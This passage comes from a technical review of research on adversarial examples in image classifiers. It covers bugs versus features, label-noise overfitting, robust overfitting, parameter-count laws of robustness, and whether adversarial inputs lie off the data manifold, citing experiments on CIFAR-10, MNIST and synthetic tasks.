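| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The attack almost always fooled its target network but almost never fooled a new one. Networks trained on the relabelled images learned the visible content with its shifted labels, and so did much worse than guessing on the ordinary task. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features but that "bugs are abundant as well". The result also counts against Wallace's idea, because the attacked network gives these images their new labels as reliably as it does images made with PGD, yet training on them does not transfer its ability to classify photographs.

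Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that repairing bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit those features. They added that the new attack strengthened the connection between transfer and useful learning, since models learned nothing useful from images that did not transfer. The attack's result fell on the same trend line as the results for their five architectures.

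In their reply, they also addressed whether PGD adds only a trace of non-robust features. If it did, they argued, a network trained on fixed targets should mostly learn the visible content. Their own network had instead scored 43.7% on correct labels and 16.2% on shifted ones. But when the experiment was repeated with L∞ perturbations, a network trained on ordinary PGD examples mostly learned the visible content, scoring 40.4% on shifted labels and 23.7% on correct ones. Whether a new network learns more from the faint pattern or the visible content seems to depend on the attack and the training details.

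The 2.5% result needs careful interpretation because the attack's second term may strengthen general patterns for the true class, as well as avoiding those for the target class. The relabelled data would then associate the true-class patterns with the wrong label, which alone could lower accuracy on the ordinary task. Choosing targets at random removes this problem because the true class is then unrelated to the label. When Crawford and colleagues combined this attack with random targets, the new network scored 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations contained almost nothing general about the target class.

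### How often ordinary attacks find such errors

An attack designed to avoid general patterns shows that errors peculiar to one network exist, but not how often an ordinary attack exploits them. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four networks with the same recipe as the attacked one but different random seeds. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities and measured how far an attack moved that average:

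J = D(F(x), F(x_adv)) / average D(F(x₁), F(x₂))

Here F is the average output and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The denominator averages over pairs of unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. If J is 1, the four networks' outputs differ as much between the image and its altered version as they do, on average, between unaltered images of the two classes. If J is near 0, the outputs barely change, and the researchers call the example an adversarial bug.

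They ran targeted PGD on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and calculated J for every successful attack. They did the same for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst small change to the weights themselves:

minimize over w the average of max L(w + v, x, y), where |v| < r

| ε | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: successful attacks with J below 0.05 | Sharpness-aware network: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware network: successful attacks with J below 0.05 |
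|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

For the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest ε and almost none were at the largest. The number of bugs still rose at first, because few attacks succeed at 1/255. The network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, so bugs affected roughly 14% of test images at 1/255, 29% at 3/255 and 10% at 5/255.

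Bugs still exist at an ε of 8/255, despite the 0.1% result. Nakkiran searched for them at that ε and found them for nearly every image. An attack that only follows the gradient tends to find general patterns once ε is large enough to alter them. In the ordinary network, altering them took an average L∞ change of 0.013, or about 3/255.

The choice of threshold also matters, since at 1/255, 23.1% of successful attacks had a J below 0.01 and 64.3% had one below 0.10. A general pattern could sometimes produce a low J too, if the image was so close to the attacked network's boundary that a slight change to the pattern was enough. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features, and warn that the measure may fail where training runs differ greatly.

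But the two kinds behave differently. The researchers took adversarial images with an ε of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Images from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made not to fool the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The loss also rose more steeply around these images, so the team tried sharpness-aware minimization.

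At 1/255, sharpness-aware minimization raised accuracy under attack by almost 13 points and reduced the share of bugs from 51.4% to 9.2%. Assuming the two networks were equally accurate on clean images, attacks with a J of 0.05 or more succeeded on about 13% to 14% of test images for both, so nearly all the improvement came from removing bugs. The average change needed to alter general patterns stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, sharpness-aware minimization reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 22.3% to zero. Sharpness-aware minimization seems to remove much of the weakness specific to one network while leaving general patterns as easy to alter as before.

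### Trying to remove the fragile patterns from the data

If non-robust features cause much of the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the training set using an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they took another image at random and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as it did for the original. They gave the altered image the original's label, then trained a new network on the rebuilt set without adversarial training.

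| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, rebuilt images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made the network much more robust, so the data must affect vulnerability. But the network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap was larger in other tests. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 2.0% after training on rebuilt images and 61.6% after adversarial training.

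Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took this gap as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Bugs could explain it, since nothing in the rebuilt images discourages them. But when Crawford and colleagues ran attacks at 8/255 on a network trained on rebuilt images, only 6.4% of the successful attacks had a J below 0.05. The network had mostly gone back to fragile patterns, perhaps because the robust features in the images were made up of fragile parts.

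Springer and colleagues had proposed such a link in 2021, suggesting that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to separate oddities of the dataset. To test this, they took networks trained on relabelled perturbations and tried them on test images rebuilt to keep only robust features. On the nine ImageNet groups, networks trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24%, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored only 11% to 14%, compared with 10% from guessing. The evidence is even weaker if some non-robust features survived in the rebuilt test images, as later results suggest they might have.

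### Patterns that other kinds of training ignore

Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features are really useful. They argued that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training, not only when a network learns from labelled images. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing either robust or non-robust features, and trained networks on them with supervised learning and with three methods that need no labels. The three methods were contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts, and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

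The worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features from supervised training worked well under supervised training but poorly under the other kinds, and those from the other kinds worked poorly under supervised training. For example, images built from a contrastive network's non-robust features gave 60.0% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.7% under supervised training and 10.1% under masked-image modelling. Attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same.

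Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, a narrower finding than their title suggests. Training without labels does little to reward learning a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels, and the visible content of these images gives the network plenty else to learn. The pattern still predicts the labels of new photographs, which is all that the relabelling experiment was meant to show. Li and colleagues' results do show that the training task, like the type of model, affects which patterns networks share.

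Some of the apparent separation between kinds of training came from the choice of attack. Attacking a contrastive network's own training objective lowered its classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation away from that of the original image, lowered it to 33.2%.

### Different seeds, same training set

In the experiments on bugs, Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues compared networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random seeds. Their methods can therefore identify errors specific to one training run, but they cannot distinguish a weakness specific to that sample of images from one that networks trained on other samples would share. This limits what the experiments can show about overfitting.

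Suppose a speckle is associated with cats in the CIFAR-10 training set but not in photographs generally. Networks trained on that set may all learn to use it, whatever their seed. An attack that added the speckle would then fool all of them, so J would be high and the speckle would count as a feature of the data under the ensemble measure, even though this is overfitting in the strict sense. Errors count as bugs under the measure when other networks trained on the same sample do not make them. Such errors cannot come from the sample alone, though some may need both a particular sample and a particular seed.

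The relabelling experiment can help here because it tests the new network on images outside the sample. The table shows the results each kind of weakness should produce in the two tests if it were the only one present.

| Weakness | Fools networks trained on the same data with other seeds | Relabelled perturbations teach the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Run-specific | No | No |
| Sample-specific | Yes | No |
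| Coverage gap that networks fill alike | Yes | No |
| Shared fragile pattern | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary PGD perturbations pass both tests, so they contain fragile patterns shared across models, but they may also contain chance patterns from the training sample. In the 2013 split-MNIST experiment, attacks transferred much better between models trained on the same half of the data than between models trained on different halves, which suggests that the training sample can matter a good deal.

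A variation on Nakkiran's attack could isolate the vulnerability that comes from overfitting. An experimenter would split a dataset into two disjoint halves, train several networks on each, and look for perturbations that fool every network trained on the first half but none trained on the second. If these perturbations also fooled new networks trained on the first half but not new ones trained on the second, they would be exploiting a weakness specific to the first half's examples. Comparing their minimum size with the size needed to fool networks from both halves would show how much easier overfitting makes an attacker's task.

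## What happens when overfitting is increased or reduced

A more direct test of the overfitting explanation is to increase or reduce a model's overfitting and measure how easy the model is to fool. Researchers can induce overfitting by giving some training examples random wrong labels. These labels follow no pattern that applies to new data, so a model can fit them only by memorizing incidental details of individual examples.

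### Black and white squares

Nakkiran did this with a task designed to have no fragile patterns for an attacker to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every value is 1) or all black (every value is −1), and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Each value also has random noise of up to 0.1, so every value in a white image is at least 0.9. A classifier that checks the sign of the values' sum gets the colour right after any L∞ change below 0.9.

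Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 squares for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. By then, its predictions matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, and changing each pixel value by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust.

He suggests that the network learns the colour first and memorizes the wrong labels later. Nine labels in ten agree with the colour, so learning it removes most of the early loss. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from about 1,000 mislabelled squares. A mislabelled white square differs from a correctly labelled one only in its pixel noise. The two are about 4.5 apart in the L2 norm, while a white square and a black one are about 111 apart. To give the two white squares opposite labels, the network's output has to change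 about 25 times as steeply as it does to separate white from black. The usual measure of this steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input.

A classifier's output can be steep near the mislabelled squares without making new squares vulnerable. For example, a classifier could go by colour except within an L2 distance of 1 of each mislabelled training square, where it would give that square's wrong label. It would fit every training label, but an attacker would have to change a new square by at least 0.06 in the L∞ norm to reach one of these regions. The ResNet18 failed under changes a sixth of that size, so its vulnerability came from how it fitted the wrong labels as well as from fitting them at all.

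### Why memorized labels can endanger other inputs

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with enough data, any classifier that memorizes wrong labels is vulnerable to adversarial examples. In a simple case of the theorem, the inputs fall into equally likely balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and some of the training labels are wrong. If every ball contains a mislabelled training example and the classifier has fitted them all, an attacker can fool it at every input with a change of at most 2ρ, because no two points in a ball are farther apart than that.

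A training example lands in a given ball with a wrong label with probability η/k. The probability that none of n examples does so is at most e^(−ηn/k). Adding this up over the k balls, the probability that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ once

n ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/δ)

With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and 76,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every input is vulnerable. The classifier can still be almost perfect on new data, because its errors may occupy only a tiny region around each mislabelled example.

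Sanyal and colleagues tested this on a task built from just two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one or the other, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the images in each class were so alike that the network could not memorize the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. Stronger noise gave it enough detail to memorize them. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of rates of label flipping, while error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theorem predicts. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, before the network had fitted the mislabelled images.

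A model can fit noisy data completely and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports, based on theory, that such a model's error under attack can become extremely large, even if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is robust.

The division into balls is a strong assumption for real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) remove it in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. They prove that if a classifier fits all the noisy labels, an attacker can fool it on at least a quarter of inputs, provided the inputs lie in a bounded region and the training set is large enough. But the required training set size grows with the number of balls needed to cover that region. For MNIST with perturbations limited to 0.2 in L∞ norm, they estimate it at about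 10^784 examples, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000.

No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere, where some classifier can fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and still resist attack almost everywhere, much like the colour classifier with small exceptions. The strong effect in real networks must therefore depend on the data or on which solutions training tends to find.

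Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the second possibility with data that lie along a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier makes an exception only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Another makes T-shaped exceptions, each with a stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Both fit the training labels, but an attacker can make the second classifier misclassify any point below the bar by moving it slightly upward. They offer this as an illustration of what networks may do, not as an exact account.

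### Wrong labels in real datasets

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in two ordinary datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ordinary networks had memorized the ones they identified. But they concluded that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized wrong labels alone can explain, and that removing those labels would not make the classifiers robust.

Paleka and Sanyal's experiments with human labeling mistakes support this. They trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 with labels chosen by a majority of three people, about 9% of which were wrong. Although the networks had fitted these mistakes, they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. Random mistakes at the same rate reduced robustness more. Random mistakes were also worse than human ones on CIFAR-100, where the human error rate was about 40%.

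The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that leaving an image out of training raised a network's loss on that image more if people had mislabelled it. Unusual images have few close neighbours, so memorizing their wrong labels puts fewer other images at risk. Random noise also mislabels typical images, which have many neighbours. The white squares are an extreme case, because they are all nearly alike.

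Adversarial training reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary convolutional network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labeled images would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

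Adversarial training can also fail to teach a network the correct labels for rare images, because the network has little basis for distinguishing an unusual dog from a cat mislabelled "dog". Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not. This is one reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. A ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10 was 95.25% accurate on clean test images, compared with 81.62% for one trained against changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.

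### Tilting the boundary

A two-dimensional drawing shows how far a boundary can tilt, in the way Tanay and Griffin describe, with little loss of accuracy. The data form a long, thin, horizontal cloud, with one class on the left and the other on the right. The boundary starts as a vertical line through the middle and rotates until it runs just above one class and just below the other.

If the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 along the cloud and one-millionth across it, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. But for a point one unit from the middle, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. Tilting the boundary further would reduce the distance more.

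Tanay and Griffin measure a classifier's tilt against a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Some tilt improves accuracy on new images, because directions in which the data vary little can still contain real information about the class, but it also makes the classifier easier to fool. They attribute tilt to overfitting only when it exceeds that of the most accurate linear classifier. A classifier tilted further than that is easier to fool and no more accurate.

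They produced this kind of tilt with two classes of images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could be expected to have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. A regularized linear support vector machine had a training error of 2.2% and tilted by only 3°. Without regularization, it fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and tilted by 87°. Barely visible changes that looked like random noise could then fool it.

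On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the tilt grew from about 4° with the strongest regularization to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With regularization weaker than that, training error approached zero while test error rose, so at least part of the extra tilt was overfitting in the strict sense.

Regularization did not prevent the tilt when the researchers rescaled the data first. They tried two common methods, normalizing each pixel and whitening, which gives the main directions of variation equal variance, and chose the best-performing regularization for each. The tilts were about 86° and 90° respectively, although the test errors were only 1.2% and 1.5%. After whitening, a change of around 10^−18 could alter the classifier's answer. Because the penalty applied to the rescaled data, using a direction that originally had tiny variance added very little to it.

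Tanay and Griffin count these as cases of overfitting. But both rescalings slightly improved accuracy, so the extra tilt may partly have resulted from using real information. Because the noise-like perturbations look similar, Tanay and Griffin also suggest that overfitting causes a nonlinear form of tilting in deep networks, but they did not test this.

### Models that resist overfitting but not attacks

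Models that do not overfit can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so overfitting is not the whole cause. The linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained with the strongest weight decay had an error of 21.2% on training images and 20% on test images. It underfitted the training set, yet the attack fooled it every time.

Stronger weight decay made the attack harder, raising the average distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.14. Weight decay must have changed the direction or position of the boundaries, because shrinking all of a linear classifier's weights and offsets by the same factor leaves its boundary in place. This fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that strong regularization reduces the boundary's tilt.

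At a distortion of 0.14 (an L2 norm of 3.9), some of the altered digits may have become ambiguous. Tanay and Griffin make a related objection to using linear models as evidence about deep networks. The changes that fool a linear classifier on the 3s and 7s are plainly visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. A linear classifier that does not overfit can therefore be vulnerable for a different reason than a deep network.

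Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and model averaging did not significantly reduce deep networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Dropout switches off random units during training to discourage the network from relying on particular combinations. All twelve networks in their MNIST ensemble used it, and the ensemble was still easy to fool. The researchers also trained a Boltzmann machine, which models the images themselves as well as their labels, to see whether learning what real digits look like would help. Its error rate was 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% on adversarial ones.

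Weight decay also failed, because a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% training error and smaller values gave no regularization benefit. Adding random noise during training had little effect. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 86.2% and 90.4% for networks trained with two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

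All these attacks used an ε of 0.25, which is too large to reveal a moderate effect. If a method doubled the smallest change needed to fool a network from 0.05 to 0.1, the error rate at 0.25 might hardly change. The results show that ordinary ways of reducing overfitting do not remove the vulnerability, but they do not rule out that overfitting contributes to it. Demontis and colleagues tried several perturbation sizes and found that weakly regularized models were easier to attack.

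Sanyal and colleagues found that the choice of labels also affects robustness, even when the images stay the same. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, then combined its scores into the dataset's broader groups. Under attack, it made fewer errors than a network trained directly on the broad groups, at every perturbation size they tried. They suggest that training on the detailed classes gives a network better features, while training on the broad groups can produce decision boundaries that are too simple to be robust.

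### Overfitting during adversarial training

Adversarial training can cause a different kind of overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that as training continues, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, while the loss on attacked training images keeps improving. They call this robust overfitting, and it is overfitting in the strict sense.

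The table compares robust accuracy at its peak with the average over the last five epochs. The L∞ and L2 limits were 8/255 and 128/255, except on ImageNet, where they were 4/255 and 76/255.

| Dataset | L∞: peak | L∞: end of training | L2: peak | L2: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
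| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering the rate more gradually did not prevent the later decline and made the peak lower.

Rice and colleagues found that, without extra data, the best remedy for overfitting was to stop training early. Using 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop, they obtained a robust accuracy of 53.1% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. Training to the end with penalties on the weights, or with images that were partly masked or blended together, gave between 44.8% and 51.2%. Adding extra images with machine-generated labels and picking the best epoch gave 59.8%.

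Robust overfitting cannot explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable. An ordinary network classifies almost no CIFAR-10 images correctly under an L∞ attack of 8/255, while an adversarially trained one still gets 48.6% right after overfitting, so overfitting removes only part of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Stopping early made the network fully robust with the squares, but it doesn't here, because the attack succeeds on 43.2% of test images even when robustness is at its peak.

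Research since 2025 has offered two main explanations of what changes after the peak. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10. But wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for "truck", which adds to the loss when the label is only "car". Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less other evidence to use when an attacker alters those features.

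To test this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on adversarial test images, then measured how similar the contributions were between classes. The similarity rose until epoch 108 of 200, when robust accuracy peaked, and then fell. When the network learned from another network's probabilities, which can indicate that a car looks partly like a truck, the similarity changed little and robust overfitting was milder. The results fit the proposal, but the similarity could also have fallen as a side effect of memorization, which the researchers think happens at the same time.

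*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives memorized noise a larger role. It examines test images that the network classified robustly at peak robustness but not at the end of training. The final network still classified most of them correctly when unaltered, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as ε increased. The paper proposes that the network keeps the useful features but also learns accidental noise, which an attacker can use to override them. Accuracy on clean images would not reveal this damage, just as it does not reveal a tilted boundary.

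Transfer tests could help separate the two accounts. Networks trained on separate halves of the data would memorize different noise. If that noise causes the decline, attacks should transfer between the networks less well after the peak than before it. If the networks instead drop the same shared features, there is no such reason to expect transfer to fall.

Changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, does not remove robust overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, learns faster at first. By epoch 10 to 15, it reached about 40% to 44% accuracy against attacks under several norms combined, compared with 25% to 35% for standard gradient descent. Several Muon runs still showed robust overfitting later in training.

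### Do large networks overfit into fragility?

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. This is evidence against the idea that large networks are fragile because they are large, even though they can easily memorize noise.

The theorem concerns n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p adjustable parameters of reasonable size. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. No model can have a lower mean squared error than σ² on new data, so a model whose training error is σ² − τ has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

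(τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For MNIST, with one parameter for each of the 60,000 training images, the square root is 28. Bringing it down to 1 takes 784 times as many parameters, or about 47 million.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant L take nearly the same value on most inputs. The probability that one such function, chosen in advance, fits n noisy labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

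A small model that fits noise must therefore be steep somewhere, while a large one can be smooth. Rice and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the width of adversarially trained networks. Wider networks generally reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but overfitting from training too long lowered robust accuracy at every size.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated what the theorem implies for real images, but called the estimate "highly speculative". They assumed that MNIST digits vary in only 15 to 150 meaningful directions, which would mean a model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The estimate is closer to these results than the 60,000 parameters suggested by counting images, but it depends heavily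 on the assumed number of directions.

The requirement also depends on the kind of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point in the input space, which may be far from any real image, so a large constant does not prove that typical images are vulnerable.

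A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee good robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (Das et al., 2026) proves that a smooth model that fits noise will have a gap between its robust error on training data and on new data. If the model fits the training labels perfectly, the gap is at least σ² − L²ε², where σ² is the variance of the label noise, L is the model's Lipschitz constant, and ε is the attacker's L2 limit. This minimum gap comes from the noise in new labels, which no model can predict, so it would exist even without an attacker.

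The squares show that having enough parameters does not ensure a robust network. A classifier that goes by colour, with small exceptions for the mislabelled squares, has to store about 1,000 squares of 3,072 values each, or about 3 million numbers. A ResNet18 has around 11 million weights, so its size did not prevent it from fitting the wrong labels robustly, but ordinary training produced a fragile solution.

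## Where adversarial inputs lie relative to the data

Coverage gaps can cause adversarial examples only if attacks move images into regions where the data source produces few or no images. Researchers have tested this by estimating how likely the altered images are, how far they lie from the training set, and whether they leave the surface that ordinary images lie on.

### Density, distance and the data manifold

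The density at an image x, written p(x), measures how often the source yields images very close to x. Nobody knows p for photographs, but a generative model can estimate it. PixelCNN, a network of this kind, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

An input's distance to the training set depends on which training examples were drawn, as well as on the source they were drawn from. Researchers usually compare features computed by a network to measure this distance, because two photographs of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel.

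The data manifold is a low-dimensional surface that contains the source's images. For example, six numbers can describe how a printed letter is shifted, slanted, resized and rotated, so the resulting images form a six-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional pixel space. Images off the surface have zero probability density.

An unusual image can be far from every training example and still lie on the manifold. A large enough sample would include images like it, but no sample would include images off the manifold. More data should therefore reduce errors on the manifold but won't necessarily affect errors off it.

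### Density-based detectors

In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples mainly lie where the training distribution has low density. They argued that this could also explain transfer, because classifiers trained on the same data get few examples from the same regions and will probably all make mistakes there. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and altered test images by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, using four attacks on a ResNet. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the altered images than to clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the ResNet.

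Random noise of the same size lowered density by a similar amount but did little harm to accuracy. At one threshold, the PixelCNN rated 175 of 10,000 clean test images as unlikely, compared with 9,874 of the noisy versions. The ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones, so low density alone does not cause errors.

Song and colleagues also described a classifier that copies the ResNet on likely images and guesses at random on unlikely ones. It would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. It would be almost as accurate as the ResNet on the data but behave very differently where data are scarce. The researchers attribute the ResNet's resistance to noise to a tendency that many networks share but that the dataset does not guarantee.

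The PixelDefend defence replaces each image with a more likely one nearby before classifying it. Under the strongest attack tried, it raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy from zero to 46%. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, because the researchers' attempt to attack the whole system failed when its gradients vanished. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that cut accuracy to 9% by approximating the missing gradients.

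Earlier detectors had also failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded ten of them, including one that estimates density from the features in a network's last hidden layer. On MNIST, evading that detector required larger changes to the image, increasing their average L2 size from 2.05 to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher estimated density than the original image, so evading it took no special effort.

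That 80% is consistent with the PixelCNN result. The detector compares an image's features with those of training images in the class the network assigns to the image. An attack that gets a cat classified as a dog makes the cat image's features resemble those of dogs, so its features can be typical of dogs even if its pixels are very unlikely.

The defeats show that attackers can find errors that density estimates fail to flag. Those errors may still lie where data are rare, because an estimate can be wrong far from the training data, and an attack designed against a detector will exploit its mistakes. A detector's success against ordinary attacks is also limited evidence, since it shows only where the inputs produced by those attacks lie. The same limit applies to *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that handle both images and text. It relies on the finding that attacks on CLIP, which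 matches images with captions, push image features into directions that clean images rarely use.

A difference in location between adversarial and real inputs can also come from a quirk of the dataset. One detector measured changes in the directions along which MNIST digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that these directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits and which attacks usually brighten. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement showed no detectable difference between adversarial and real images.

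They also tested how much the rarely used directions matter. They limited the input of a fully connected network to the 25 directions in which digits vary most. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, like the small networks of 2013. Fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling a network given all 784 directions. A similar restriction made no difference for convolutional networks. The rarely used directions therefore seem to account for much of the fully connected network's fragility but little of the convolutional network's.

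### Errors on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided density estimates by building a dataset with a known manifold. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained generative networks to approximate the manifold of each class.

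They compared two attacks. The ordinary one was PGD on the pixels, with an L∞ limit of 0.3. The on-manifold attack instead changes the settings z that generate the image, such as its rotation:

maximize L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), where |ζ|∞ ≤ 0.3

Here dec is the program or network that turns settings into an image. The researchers kept the class fixed, so an altered "A" should remain an "A".

Ordinary adversarial examples left the FONTS manifold almost at right angles. The nearest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation. Random noise would leave the manifold in much the same way, because on average only 6/784 of the squared length of a random change lies along a six-dimensional surface. The measurement therefore confirms that ordinary attacks end off the manifold, but does not show why their directions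 are more harmful than random ones.

On-manifold adversarial examples also exist, but they were much harder to find. They involve recognizable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and found that test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew, while the success of ordinary attacks barely changed. The average perturbation size needed to fool the network showed the same pattern on the face images, so the result does not seem to depend on using one large ε.

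On-manifold errors behave like test errors because the data source could have produced the altered images. A large enough test set would contain similar images, but an attack finds them faster. These errors become less frequent as the training set grows, which is what the overfitting explanation predicts for all adversarial examples. Off-manifold errors are much more common, and more training data does not make them less frequent.

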